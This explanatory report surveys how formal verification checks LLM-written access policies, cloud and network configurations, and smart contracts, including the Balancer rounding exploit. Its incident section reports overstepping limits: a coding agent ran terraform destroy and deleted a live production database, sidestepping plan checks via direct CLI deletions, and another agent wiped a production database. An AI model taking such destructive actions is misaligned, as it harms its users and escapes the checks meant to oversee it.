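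A policy written by the model can be easier to read than the joined floors. In the album example, it states the embargo once, as a forbid rule, whereas the floors repeat it. But the model can also add harmful rules that joined floors could not contain. The plan covers only actions that the requirements allow or restrict. If the schema also included an action for deleting tracks, and the model added a rule that let anyone delete them, no floor or ceiling would reject the policy.

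### Where the wrong policies came from

To test whether AutoCedar's plans capture what requirements mean, the researchers built 200 cases, covering 43 kinds of application, with reference policies made independently of those plans. For each case, a program compiled a structured description into a reference policy, and a language model rewrote the same description as ordinary prose. AutoCedar and a baseline in which a model wrote policies directly both worked from the prose and the correct schema, using GPT-6-Luna.

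AutoCedar's policy was equivalent to the reference in 178 cases, compared with 132 for direct generation. All 197 policies from AutoCedar's completed runs passed their own plans, but 19 of them were not equivalent to the reference. The plan was at fault in all 19 cases. In 16, a floor required access that the reference denies. In 2, a ceiling excluded access that the reference allows, and the remaining plan had both faults.

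In most of these cases, if the model had written the correct policy the first time, the verifier would have rejected it as too strict, and the model would have received a counterexample and an instruction to loosen it. Repair makes a policy fit the plan, so any mistakes in the plan end up in the policy too.

About one in ten of the verified policies was therefore wrong. The error rate could well be higher in practice, because the prose in this test came from structured descriptions and was more explicit than real requirements documents.

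A second test did use real documents, from a course-registration system, CyberChair and a health-records system called iTrust. Both methods had to write their own schemas. The researchers turned existing annotations of the documents into 316 requests with expected decisions. AutoCedar's schemas could express 270 of the requests, and its policies decided 268 of those correctly. Direct generation's schemas could express 253, and its policies decided 109 of those correctly. Most of its errors were on iTrust, where its schema's categories were too broad to capture the distinctions in the requirements. AutoCedar did well, but this test covered only sampled requests, whereas the comparison with reference policies covered every request.

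The reviewer was a language model, and it let through the mistakes behind all 19 faulty plans. These results don't show how well people would do the job. A person might have caught some of the mistakes, or might have approved the same plausible conditions.

The paper includes a study with 14 people, but their task was different from reviewing AutoCedar's conditions. They saw a request, the relevant requirements and excerpts from two anonymous policies, and chose the policy that handled the request better. In 98 answers, they preferred AutoCedar's policy 82 times and the directly generated one 8 times, and answered "tie" or "neither" 8 times. Reviewing the conditions is harder because there is no second version to compare and nobody has picked out the request that matters.

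### Training small models on the verifier's answers

AutoCedar's repair loop needs a plan, a verifier and often several model calls for each policy. In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues, from the same group, studied whether a small model could learn to write correct policies in one attempt. Their method, RAISE, trains the model on the verifier's results.

The first step was to build 5,800 scenarios across 44 domains. For each scenario, a program sampled the rules, GPT-5.5 turned them into prose, and AutoCedar, also running on GPT-5.5, produced the schema, the plan and a policy that passes the plan. Of these scenarios, 375 were kept for testing.

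On the test scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote valid Cedar 97.9% of the time but met the full plan only 33.6% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 100% and 30.7%. Both models allowed too much access more often than too little. GPT-6 Astra failed 35.7% of the checks for excess access and 20.3% of those for missing access.

Zhou and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with nine billion parameters, on 4,386 examples of verified policies. It met the full plan 2.7% of the time before training and 42.9% afterward.

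The next stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model makes several attempts at each scenario and training favors those the verifier accepts. But if every attempt fails, they all receive the same score and the model learns nothing from them. With a pass-or-fail score, this happened in 38.6% of the batches of attempts.

RAISE's most successful variant uses the verifier's explanations to get past such failures. When all eight attempts at a scenario fail, it selects up to four of the checks they failed most often and divides eight new attempts among them. For each new attempt, the model gets a hint that describes one check and, if available, includes a counterexample. If some of these attempts succeed, training adjusts the model to produce similar policies without the hint. This raised the 9B model to 46.9%. Five other ways of using the verifier's output changed its score by less than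 a point.

The best variant's gain was 15 of the 375 scenarios, in a single training run. Most of the improvement came from the earlier stage, in which the model imitated verified examples.

The explanations made a larger difference when the model could read them while correcting its work. The researchers gave the version that had learned only from examples its failed checks and counterexamples and allowed it one repair. Its score rose from 42.9% to 64.0%. When they told it only that its policy had failed, a second attempt added about 2 points, so most of the gain must have come from the failed checks and counterexamples.

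The comparison with GPT-6 Astra is harder to interpret because, as Zhou and colleagues note, the same pipeline wrote the plans for both training and testing. If a requirement is ambiguous, its plan builds in one reading. Training may teach a small model to choose the readings that the pipeline tends to use, while a model without that training is marked wrong for choosing another reasonable one. The repair experiment has a similar problem, because a failed check can reveal which reading the plan requires.

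A result in the paper's appendix adds to this suspicion. GPT-5.5, which helped build the plans, met 38.1% of them without any training, although only 82.9% of its policies were valid. Among valid policies, its rate was 46%, compared with 34% for the newer GPT-6 Astra. The main comparison leaves out GPT-5.5 because it helped build the data. A preference for its own readings would produce this pattern, though its advantage could have other causes.

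The training generalized to CedarBench, whose plans Zhou and colleagues had constructed separately. The 9B model wrote no valid policies there before training and met the full plan for 43.4% of tasks afterwards. They didn't test GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 on CedarBench, so we can't tell whether the 9B model would outperform them there too.

Learning one pipeline's interpretations may even be useful if they are the organization's own. In another experiment, the researchers invented an organization with a fixed schema and trained the 9B model on 1,024 of its cases. The model's score on new combinations of the organization's rules rose from 7.8% to 94.9%. A company that wanted similar results would first need about a thousand verified examples whose plans someone had reason to trust.

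### Checking the translation from prose

All 19 of AutoCedar's wrong policies came from errors in translating prose into a formal plan. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) describes a way to check this step when no reference policy exists. Its system translates an AI agent's instructions, tool descriptions and written policies into Cedar. Cedar's tools check the draft for invalid syntax, conflicts and empty rules, and a language model judges whether the draft matches the original text. The system doesn't build floors and ceilings for the individual requirements.

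Mondl and colleagues tested their method on an 88-rule policy for an agent that works with medical records. An earlier team had coded 23 of the rules by hand. Mondl and colleagues replayed recordings of the agent at work and counted how often their Cedar policy intervened. In one set of ordinary tasks, with no attempt to manipulate the agent, the Cedar policy blocked all 89 runs in which the agent tried to write to a record.

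Mondl and colleagues present this as stronger evidence than the overall blocking rate, which includes runs that only read data. But a policy that forbade all writing would have achieved the same score. They measured how much the policy blocked but not whether the agent could still do its job. To distinguish careful enforcement from a blanket ban, the test would also have to check that the policy allows legitimate work, such as a specified set of updates.

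Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, translate requirements into Rego, the language of a widely used tool, Open Policy Agent. Their system splits each sentence into parts such as the subject, action and condition, generates the policy, and then generates tests of both what it should allow and what it should deny. Of 372 statements, 50.3% produced policies that compiled and passed the style checks and tests, compared with 15.3% when a model worked from a single prompt.

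They also describe mistakes that a compiler accepts. A model may translate "the assigned nurse" as anyone with the role of nurse, or leave out a qualification such as "for their team". When asked to forbid an action, it may deny by default without writing a rule that forbids the action, so a permission elsewhere could still allow it. Tests can catch such mistakes if whoever writes them understood the requirement. Here the same system produces the policy and the tests, so one misreading can affect both.

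In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026) use a language model to fill in a template for each sentence of the requirements. The template records who may, must or must not do what, to which resource and under what condition. A compiler with fixed rules, rather than the model, then builds the policy as a graph, following a US standard. To check the meaning, the system rewrites each rule as an English sentence, and a separate model call judges whether the source sentence states that rule.

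The researchers ran the system on 714 sentences from public requirements documents and, with help from a language model, found errors in its output for 31 of them. The back-translation check had flagged 10.5% of the sentences (about 75) for human review, including 26 of the 31 with errors, so someone who read only the flagged sentences would miss the other five. Checks on the structure of the graph catch a much smaller share of errors. In an earlier system by the same researchers, they caught only 11 of 120 deliberately inserted errors in which a rule covered a broader resource than its sentence did.

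The judge compares each rule with one sentence and uses the two sentences before it only to work out what words such as "he" refer to, so it cannot detect that a restriction several paragraphs away also applies. AutoCedar's intent map addresses that problem by recording which restrictions cover which requests, although the map also needs a reviewer.

A solver can do part of the judge's work. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026), a model translates a rule into logic, translates the logic back into English without seeing the original, and translates that English into logic again. A solver then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they aren't, a model identifies the faulty translation and tries to repair it.

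On 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, the two formulas initially agreed for 44.7% to 67.1% of rules, depending on the model and the body of law. After repair, they agreed for 78.9% to 94.7%.

Agreement between the two formulas is weaker evidence than it may appear. If the first translation omits a condition, the English version and the second formula omit it too, and the solver correctly reports that two wrong formulas are equivalent. Repair can also increase agreement without improving the first formula, since the fault may lie in the back-translation or the second formula. When Claude Opus 4.6 diagnosed the disagreements in its own translations, it attributed more than half of them to the last translation.

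One of the researchers judged 25 of the formalizations without seeing the solver's verdict. Of the 14 that had passed, 13 were faithful and one had a minor fault. Of the 11 that had failed, 8 were faithful and 3 had minor faults. In this small sample, passing was a good sign, but when a formalization failed, the meaning had usually been lost somewhere other than in the formula being checked.

Disagreement between formalizations may be more useful for finding unclear requirements. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes *VeriMed*, a system that has a model formalize the same requirement several times and compares the versions with a solver. Persistent disagreement suggests that the requirement has more than one plausible reading. The solver can return a case where two readings differ, so the people responsible can decide which reading they intend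 before they reword the requirement.

For the musician's app, the question might be whether someone who produced a different album may download this one. The musician can answer that easily without knowing Cedar. But the question comes up only if the model's translations differ. If every translation uses `principal.isProducer`, the solver finds no difference between them, so the musician is never asked.

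## Cloud and network configuration: checking a change before it is applied

Unlike a Cedar policy, which has no effect until someone makes a request, a cloud configuration can create servers, open ports or delete databases as soon as an engineer or an AI agent applies it. The effect also depends on what is already running, so a file that was harmless one day can destroy data the next, and checking only the file will miss this.

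### From a file to a running system

Infrastructure as code means describing computer systems in text files that tools use to build and change those systems. Terraform, one of the most widely used of these tools, uses files that describe the desired result rather than the steps to reach it. A short file might declare a database, a private network to hold it, and a firewall rule that admits traffic from a web server.

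Terraform records the resources it manages in a state file. The command `terraform plan` compares the configuration with the state file and the live resources listed there, then prints the changes needed to make the resources match the configuration. Each change creates a resource, updates it in place, deletes it, or replaces it by deleting it and creating a new one. The command `terraform apply` carries out the changes through the cloud provider.

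Terraform's list of planned changes can include some that aren't apparent from the edited file. Suppose a model turns on storage encryption for an existing Amazon database, a one-line edit that most security reviewers would welcome. Amazon can't encrypt such a database in place, so Terraform plans to delete it and create an empty, encrypted one.

### What each check establishes

Engineers can check a Terraform change in four main ways, from weakest to strongest:

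| Check | What it examines | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|
| `terraform validate` | The file | Names, types and references fit the provider's schema |
| `terraform plan` | The file, the state file and the live resources | Terraform can work out a set of changes |
| Pattern rules | The file or one plan | The listed rules hold for that file or plan |
| Semantic model | Every packet, request or starting condition in the model | The property holds in all of them |

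Validation catches slips such as writing `subnet` for `subnet_id`, an example from *Multi-Agent Code-Orchestrated Generation for Reliable Infrastructure-as-Code* (2025). It can't catch everything the cloud provider will reject. Hase, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Security Policy Compliance in Infrastructure as Code*, mention a file that specifies a service in the Japan region, where the provider doesn't offer it. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, deployed model-written templates in a test account and found that 42.7% of the syntactically correct ones failed.

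Pattern rules look for known mistakes. Checkov comes with a list of security rules, while Open Policy Agent runs rules that an organization writes in Rego. Such a rule might reject any firewall opening to `0.0.0.0/0`, which means every internet address. A file could instead open the firewall to `0.0.0.0/1` and `128.0.0.0/1`, which each cover half of all addresses. Together they admit everyone, but a rule that searches for the text `0.0.0.0/0` would miss them. A semantic model treats the openings as sets of addresses and would find that together they cover every address.

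Validation, planning and pattern rules give definite answers about one file or one plan. Jana, Davidson and colleagues (2026) call all three formal verification in *TerraFormer*, but they also describe a Rego policy as a "unit-test" for the plan, which is more accurate. Only the semantic model, like Cedar's solver, gives a proof that covers every case in a defined set.

The same distinction applies to Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across a cluster of servers. A cluster can check each arriving workload against an admission rule, which determines whether that workload may run. Google's verifier for the Common Expression Language analyzes the rule itself and can prove that the rule rejects every workload of a particular kind.

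### Training a model on the checks

Checking a single plan takes little enough compute to be done many thousands of times, so Jana and colleagues used these checks to train a model. They started from 279,410 public Terraform configurations, many of them faulty, and kept those written for Amazon's cloud. When a configuration failed validation or planning, a commercial language model used the error message to try to repair it, up to five times. This left 89,843 configurations with working plans.

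The commercial model then wrote an English request for each configuration, as if from a user, and a Rego policy to test whether a configuration met the request. After adding alternative versions and edits, the researchers had 152,475 examples of writing a configuration from scratch and 52,516 of changing an existing one. The repair loops cost about $15,000.

They trained two sizes of an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder, first to imitate these examples and then by reinforcement learning. An attempt scored 0 if it failed validation and 0.5 if it passed validation but had no working plan. With a working plan it scored 1 plus the fraction of the policy's rules that it satisfied. The result, TerraFormer, passed all three checks much more often than the model it started from. These are the figures for the larger version, which has 14 billion parameters:

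| Test | Before training | TerraFormer | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IaC-Eval (458 tasks) | 15.5% | 31.4% | 35.4% |
| The researchers' own writing tasks (704) | 6.4% | 18.0% | 16.9% |
| The researchers' own editing tasks (740) | 35.5% | 55.1% | 52.0% |

TerraFormer beat the much larger Claude model, which dates from early 2025, only on tests from the pipeline that produced its training data. As with RAISE's policies, some of that advantage may come from learning patterns specific to the pipeline. IaC-Eval, which other researchers published in 2024, is better evidence, and TerraFormer's score on it still doubled.

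Configurations that produced a working plan often failed to do what the prompt asked. On IaC-Eval, 72.9% of TerraFormer's configurations produced a working plan, but fewer than half of those met the task's policy.

The checks also missed any faults that only the cloud provider would detect, because Jana and colleagues never deployed the configurations. When a configuration failed its policy during the building of the dataset, the commercial model rewrote the policy until the configuration passed, which could have removed a requirement that the configuration should have met. A review of 100 sampled examples by cloud experts eases this concern, since in 91% of their ratings the policy captured the prompt's intent to a significant extent. But the prompts were descriptions of finished configurations, so they probably had fewer gaps than real requests.

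### Requirements that nobody stated

Newer models make fewer of the mistakes of form that validation catches. In *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, Jouini (2026) updated 186 of the IaC-Eval tasks and recorded the stage of each failure. GPT-4o passed 41.4% on its first attempt, and 76 of its 109 failures came at validation. GPT-5.4 passed 62.4%. Of its 70 failures, 28 came at validation, 14 at planning and 28 at the policy check.

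Error messages helped less with policy failures. When GPT-4o could look up documentation and retry up to three times, it passed 84.4% of tasks, but 14 attempts still broke a policy. Jouini then showed it the text of the policies, and policy failures fell to 3. Most of the 14 probably broke rules that the prompt had never stated. From the policies, the model could also learn which interpretation of an ambiguous prompt would pass.

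Security rules are often unstated too. DPIaC-Eval, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, has 153 tasks that use CloudFormation, Amazon's counterpart to Terraform. Their system returned deployment errors to the model, which raised Claude 3.5's success rate from 30.2% on the first attempt to 95.5% within 15 attempts. They also ran Checkov on templates from six models. Of the templates to which at least one rule applied, only 8.4% passed every applicable rule.

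That figure makes the templates look worse than they are, because on average they passed 75.3% of the individual checks. A template with a 75.3% chance of passing each of nine independent checks would pass all nine about 8% of the time. The contrast with deployment still matters, because the models received deployment errors and learned to avoid them but never received the security findings.

Hase and colleagues ran Checkov on configurations that 11 models had written for the original IaC-Eval prompts. The configurations typically broke 5 to 15 rules each. About 70% of the violations were in Checkov's two lowest severity categories, and none were in the highest. Configurations from GPT-5.1-codex-mini, the newest OpenAI model in the study, had 3,440 violations, 253 of them of high severity. Models that declared more resources tended to break more rules, so a more thorough answer could look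 less secure.

Neither study reports how engineers' own files would score on the same tasks, so the counts don't show that models are worse than people. *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (2026) notes that files written by people also often break security rules. Like the generic checks for access policies, Checkov's rules don't account for what a particular company needs, so some violations may be intended, such as a public storage folder for a website.

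### Proving what a playbook will do

Ansible, another infrastructure-as-code tool, runs a list of tasks, called a playbook, on existing machines. A task might install a package or create a user. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents Astrogator, a verifier for playbooks. It analyzes how a playbook would act on machines in general, without information about the files, users or operating system of a particular one.

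The specification is a formal query that reads almost like English, such as `install zsh; set default shell for user="dev" to zsh`. The user confirms that it expresses what they want. The query leaves out technical details that the user may not know, such as the package name for the Python library numpy on Debian, a version of Linux, which is `python3-numpy`. Astrogator takes these details from a knowledge base that the researchers compiled by hand.

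Astrogator then translates the query and the playbook into a small language that describes changes to a machine. A symbolic interpreter runs both translations, using placeholders for unknown values. When it reaches a condition such as "if the system is Debian", it follows both branches and records the assumption behind each. For each translation, it produces a list of possible starting conditions and the changes that would follow from them. For every entry in the query's list, Astrogator looks for an entry in the playbook's list with compatible starting conditions and the required changes.

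One task was to install numpy on both Debian and Red Hat systems. A playbook that uses Debian's installer everywhere has the right changes for Debian but no entry that matches the query for Red Hat, so Astrogator rejects it. All 60 playbooks that the models wrote for this task were wrong, and Astrogator rejected them all.

Six models each wrote ten playbooks for each of 21 tasks, 1,260 in total. The researchers ran them on virtual machines and judged 334 correct. Astrogator accepted 277 of the correct playbooks (83%) and rejected 856 of the 926 incorrect ones (92%). Most of the models were small, which partly explains why so few playbooks were correct.

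Astrogator rejected 57 correct playbooks, an error that wastes time but does no damage. Many of these playbooks differed harmlessly from the knowledge base. For instance, the shell program zsh can be found at both `/bin/zsh` and `/usr/bin/zsh`, but the knowledge base listed only one.

The 70 incorrect playbooks that Astrogator accepted are more serious, since they made up a fifth of all the playbooks it accepted. In 49 of them, the task was to copy a file from one place to another on the remote machine, but the models copied a file from the controlling computer instead. That would give the right result if the two files had the same contents, and Astrogator allows a playbook to rely on such assumptions. It can list them for the user, but in this evaluation it accepted the playbooks without anyone reading the list.

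Astrogator also allows extra actions, because a playbook may reasonably install a program it needs. Seven of the accepted playbooks did something harmful this way. Some overwrote a file that they should have created only if it was missing, and others restarted a machine that didn't need restarting. Of the 70 mistakes, two came from Ansible features that Astrogator modeled wrongly or not at all, and the other 68 came from the specification gap. A user who read the listed assumptions and actions might have caught many of those 68, but the researchers didn't test this. They also wrote the queries themselves, so the results don't show how often a model would translate a request correctly or a user would notice a wrong query.

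### Where packets can go

Routers and firewalls also run on configuration files, and a semantic model of these files can cover every packet. *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (2026) distinguishes data-plane verification, which checks how the network currently forwards packets, from control-plane verification, which checks that a configuration will produce forwarding that meets some intent. Batfish, an open-source tool, reads the configuration files, works out the forwarding tables that the routers would compute from them, and analyzes where packets could go. Engineers can therefore check a change before it reaches any equipment.

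Suppose an office has guest Wi-Fi on router 1 and a payroll server on router 2. The routers have a direct link and a backup route through router 3. A filter on the direct link drops packets from guest addresses to the payroll server. The addresses, ports and protocol number in a packet's header total 104 bits, giving about 2 × 10³¹ possible headers, so a verifier uses formulas to describe whole sets of packets.

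G stands for "the source is a guest address" and P for "the destination is the payroll server". Guest packets for the server satisfy G AND P. Router 1 sends them over the direct link, where the filter passes only packets that satisfy NOT (G AND P). A guest packet for the server that passed the filter would have to satisfy both formulas, which is impossible, so no guest packet reaches the server.

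If the direct link fails, router 1 switches to the backup route, which has no filter. Every packet that satisfies G AND P then arrives, and any one of them is a counterexample. The earlier proof was correct, but it covered only a network with all its links working. Three links can be working or failed in eight combinations, so a verifier could compute the forwarding tables for each and repeat the proof. The proof also assumes that guests use guest addresses. If a laptop can forge its source address, the starting set has to include those packets.

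Systems that use language models to configure networks vary in how much of this they check. In *LLM-Based Config Synthesis requires Disambiguation* (2025), GPT-4 writes a new rule for a packet filter or routing policy, and Batfish proves that the rule meets a specification. GPT-4 also writes the specification from the same request, so both can contain the same misreading. The new rule may also conflict with existing ones, in which case the system has the user choose between possible versions by showing example inputs that they would treat differently. The user can answer without reading the configuration, as with VeriMed's questions about ambiguous requirements.

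*GraphCue for SDN Configuration Code Synthesis* (2025) builds a test network and checks whether selected endpoints can reach each other. This is testing, so it can miss paths between other endpoints. The verifier in *An LLM-based Agentic Framework for Accessible Network Control* (2025) mainly improved syntax. On a standard data-center layout, only 33.33% of the model's configurations had correct syntax at first, and the model corrected 87.5% of the syntax errors within five rounds of feedback from the verifier. Of the verified configurations, 76.92% deployed without errors.

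The remaining faults included missing deny rules. These are easy to overlook because the network still works for its intended users and passes connectivity tests. Only checking a property that some packets must not arrive would reveal the fault.

### A valid change that deleted a live database

On February 26, 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a small website to Amazon's cloud. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, he added the site to the Terraform setup that already ran his course platform, although the agent advised keeping the two separate. Fortune covered what followed, and Grigorev gave a full account in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, on the newsletter alexeyondata.

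Grigorev had changed computers and left the state file on the old one. With no record of the existing resources, Terraform planned to create everything again. He noticed the long list and stopped the run, but it had already created some duplicates. He asked the agent to delete them, then copied over the Terraform folder from his old computer so that the agent could compare the two sets of resources.

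The agent unpacked the folder, which replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live platform. It then ran `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything listed in the state file, reasoning that Terraform should remove what Terraform had created. The command deleted the platform's network, servers, automatic backups and database, which held two and a half years of students' work. Amazon's support staff found a remaining snapshot and restored it 24 hours later.

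Validating the configuration would not have helped, since the command did exactly what it is meant to do with that state file. The property that would have blocked it is that no plan may delete a production database without a person's explicit approval. In Rego, a rule for finding such deletions can be very short:

```
deny contains change.address if {
  some change in input.resource_changes
  change.type == "aws_db_instance"
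  "delete" in change.change.actions
}
```

The rule returns every Amazon database that a plan would delete. If it finds any, the deployment process would stop and wait for approval. Terraform lists a replacement as a deletion and a creation, so the rule also catches the encryption edit described earlier. The check needs no semantic model, because Terraform can save a plan and later apply only that plan, so checking every entry in it shows what that run will try to delete.

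The check works only if the agent can't avoid it. Claude Code ran the destroy command directly, and it had already been deleting resources with Amazon's command-line tool, which produces no Terraform plan. A stronger property is that none of the agent's credentials allow it to delete the production database or turn off its protection. A verifier such as Zelkova can check this from the access policies. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev similarly argues for limiting access rather than trying to block each dangerous command.

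Afterward, Grigorev turned on deletion protection in Terraform and Amazon's cloud, moved the state file to shared storage, and stopped letting agents run Terraform commands. He now reviews every plan himself. The rule about deletions wouldn't have caught the first mistake, because the plan that duplicated the platform only created resources. A person who knew the platform already existed could see at once that the plan was wrong.

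*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. It's my fault"; Antipov, 2026) reports that another agent, Claude Opus 5, mistook a production database for a test one and wiped it, and that backups recovered only part of the data.

### Choosing a rule that is safe to enforce

The Rego rule covers only one type of database, but the company wants to protect all its live data. A plan that deleted storage folders or disks holding live data would still pass. A model asked to formalize "do not delete live data" might propose several rules, some stricter than others, and somebody has to choose among them.

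*Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) gives a method, developed at Amazon Web Services, for making this choice. A rule is safe to enforce if everything it accepts meets the intent. It may be stricter than the intent, which makes it less convenient, but it must not be weaker. A model proposes several formulas, and a solver arranges them from strongest to weakest. The search starts from the strongest formulas that meet the intent and moves toward weaker ones. At each step, a language model judges whether the extra cases the weaker formula would allow still meet the intent.

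For the deleted database, three candidates might be:

1. No plan deletes anything.
2. No plan deletes a resource that stores data.
3. No plan deletes a database.

The second rule also allows plans that delete resources without data, such as an unused firewall rule, and these plans still meet the intent. The third would also allow plans that delete storage folders and disks, so the search stops at the second. If the language model had wrongly objected to the second rule, the company would have had a rule that was too strict but still safe, because only a wrong approval can let a violation through.

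In 20 expert-judged cases, every formula this method selected was safe to enforce. Choosing the formula that the largest number of proposals agreed on was unsafe in 25% of cases. On a further 152 statements, Acar and Goldweber confirmed three unsafe selections. There may have been more, because they inspected only the cases a model had flagged.

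## Smart contracts: proving properties of code that holds money

Alexey Grigorev got his database back because Amazon still had a snapshot, but people who lose money through a faulty smart contract rarely have a similar way to recover it. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many independent computers maintain. It can hold digital money and pay it out without an intermediary such as a bank. Bartoletti and Lipparini (2026), in *Neuroforger*, explain that nobody can change a contract's code after deployment, and that anyone can call its functions, often without authorization. They cite an estimate of more than $6 billion in losses from attacks. Most losses came from errors in a contract's own logic, which tools that search for familiar bugs tend to miss.

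Contracts have one built-in defense. A function can test a condition and, if it is false, revert the transaction, undoing everything the transaction has done. But this only helps if a developer thought of the condition beforehand.

### Rules and invariants

The Certora Prover is a widely used verifier for contracts in Solidity, the most popular smart-contract language. A user gives it the contract and a separate file of rules. According to Certora's *Technology Overview*, the tool compiles both into a formula for an SMT solver.

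Certora's *ERC20 Example* starts with a simple contract that records how many tokens each user owns. Its `transfer` function should move an amount from the caller to a recipient. In simplified notation, a first attempt at a rule is:

```
rule transferMovesAmount(recipient, amount) {
    senderBefore    = balanceOf(sender);
    recipientBefore = balanceOf(recipient);

    transfer(recipient, amount);

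    assert balanceOf(sender)    == senderBefore - amount;
    assert balanceOf(recipient) == recipientBefore + amount;
}
```

The solver must prove that both assertions hold for every sender, recipient, amount and set of starting balances, provided the transfer doesn't revert. It finds a counterexample in which the sender and the recipient are the same person. The contract correctly leaves that person's balance unchanged, but the rule mistakenly requires it to go down and up at once.

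The corrected rule treats a transfer to oneself separately. If the sender and recipient are different users with starting balances *s* and *r*, the code subtracts the amount *a* from the sender's balance and adds it to the recipient's, leaving *s* − *a* and *r* + *a*, as the rule requires. If they are the same user, the balance ends at *s* − *a* + *a*, which is *s*. The function reverts if the sender has too little money, so there are no other cases.

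This rule covers a single call. An invariant is a property that holds in every state the contract can reach, however many calls people make. For a token, a typical invariant is that the total supply equals the sum of all balances. According to Certora's *Invariants*, the prover checks that the property holds when the contract is created and that every function preserves it, much like a proof of a loop invariant.

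A token transfer subtracts and adds the same amount, so neither the sum nor the supply changes. Minting, which creates tokens, increases both by the same amount, and burning, which destroys tokens, reduces both by the same amount. The invariant therefore holds in every reachable state, because each one results from creating the contract and then making some number of calls. If a developer forgot to update the supply when minting, the second check would fail and the solver would return a call that breaks the invariant.

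The guarantee doesn't cover calls to any function the user tells the prover to skip. The prover also follows loops only up to a set number of passes, as described in *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens* (2026).

### Balancer's rounding error

Balancer is an exchange that runs on smart contracts. Depositors put two or more kinds of token into a pool and receive pool tokens, which represent their share. Traders swap one kind of token for another with the pool, at a price the contract calculates.

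In 2022, Certora examined the stable pools in version 2 of Balancer, which hold tokens of similar or known relative value. Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) lists the two properties it proved:

- Users' balances of pool tokens never add up to more than the total supply.
- Nobody can mint pool tokens without a corresponding increase in the pool's assets.

On November 3, 2025, attackers took more than $100 million from Balancer pools on nine blockchain networks, according to Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem*. The attack did not violate either property.

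The fault was in how the contract rounded. Contracts calculate in whole numbers, and a typical token consists of 10¹⁸ indivisible units. To compare tokens of different value, the pool multiplied each amount by an exchange rate and dropped any fraction. When a trader asked for a particular amount of a token, the pool rounded down the value of that amount and so charged too little. The usual principle is to round in the pool's favor, which here means rounding up.

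The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. It also uses a fixed price and no fees, whereas Balancer calculates prices from a curve. Suppose a pool holds 100 units of token A, worth 1 each, and 100 units of token B, worth 0.9 each. There are 190 pool tokens, so each is worth 1. A trader arrives with 10 units of B and makes two swaps:

1. The trader sells 10 units of B. Their value is exactly 9, so the pool pays 9 units of A.
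2. The trader asks for 11 units of B. Their value is 9.9, which the pool rounds down to 9, so it charges 9 units of A.

The trader now has 11 units of B, one more than at the start, and the depositors have paid for it:

| | Units of A | Units of B | Value of the pool | Pool tokens | Value per pool token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 190 | 190 | 1 |
| After the first swap | 91 | 110 | 190 | 190 | 1 |
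| After the second swap | 100 | 99 | 189.1 | 190 | 0.995 |

Both properties from 2022 still hold, because the trader never touched the pool tokens. With correct rounding, the 11 units would have cost 10 units of A, and the trader had only 9.

The pool never loses a whole unit in such a swap. When a trade involves quintillions of units, that is far too little to matter, so the attackers had to make the amounts tiny. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), at the security firm OpenZeppelin, describe how they did it. Balancer lets a trader make a batch of swaps and settle only the net result at the end, so an attacker could spend pool tokens they didn't yet own. A typical attack had three stages:

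1. The attacker swapped borrowed pool tokens for the pool's other tokens, until the pool held only about 100,000 units or fewer of each.
2. The attacker repeated a cycle of three swaps. The first left 18 units of one token in the pool, the second bought 17 of them, and the third restored the balances so that the cycle could start again.
3. The attacker bought back enough pool tokens to repay the loan and kept the difference.

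The second swap in each cycle caused the loss. At an exchange rate of about 1.058, the 17 units counted as 17.99, which the contract rounded down to 17. This was an error of about 5.5%. BlockSec's *In-Depth Analysis* (2025) examines an attack with 25 such cycles and explains why the error made the last stage profitable. The contract priced a pool token by dividing its estimate of the pool's total value by the number of pool tokens. Each underpayment reduced that estimate, so the pool tokens became cheaper to buy back.

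Payment Expert (2025) reported that Balancer could stop trading in some pools, but that the period for pausing other, older pools had ended. Balancer later put the theft at $121.1 million and the amount protected or recovered at $45.7 million, according to AMBCrypto's *Balancer recovers $45.7M after $121M hack*.

Human reviewers had come close to finding the fault. The developers had noted in a code comment that the code always rounded the same way. They expected the effect to be minimal, and expected no error unless a later contract changed how the scaling worked. In September 2021, Balancer added a type of pool that changed it. A month later, Trail of Bits reported a related rounding problem in another type of pool but couldn't tell whether anyone could exploit it, so it marked the severity as undetermined. The firm reviewed the vulnerable pools in 2022, but the mathematical library those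 pools relied on was outside the review's scope.

None of these analyses attributes the code to AI. The specification gap would have been the same if a model had written the code, because the 2022 proofs would still have passed.

### The properties that were missing

After the attack, Certora named two further properties that would have exposed the fault:

- **Round trip**: swapping one token for another and then swapping back never leaves the trader with more than they started with.
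- **Share value**: no user's action reduces the value of a pool token.

In the illustration, the trader starts with 10 units of B and ends with 11, which breaks the round-trip property. A prover that considers every possible amount would find a pair of swaps like this one, even though any loss in ordinary trades would be too small to notice. The second swap also breaks the share-value property on its own, because it lowers a pool token's value from 1 to 0.995. The real attack depended on making pool tokens cheaper, which the share-value property forbids.

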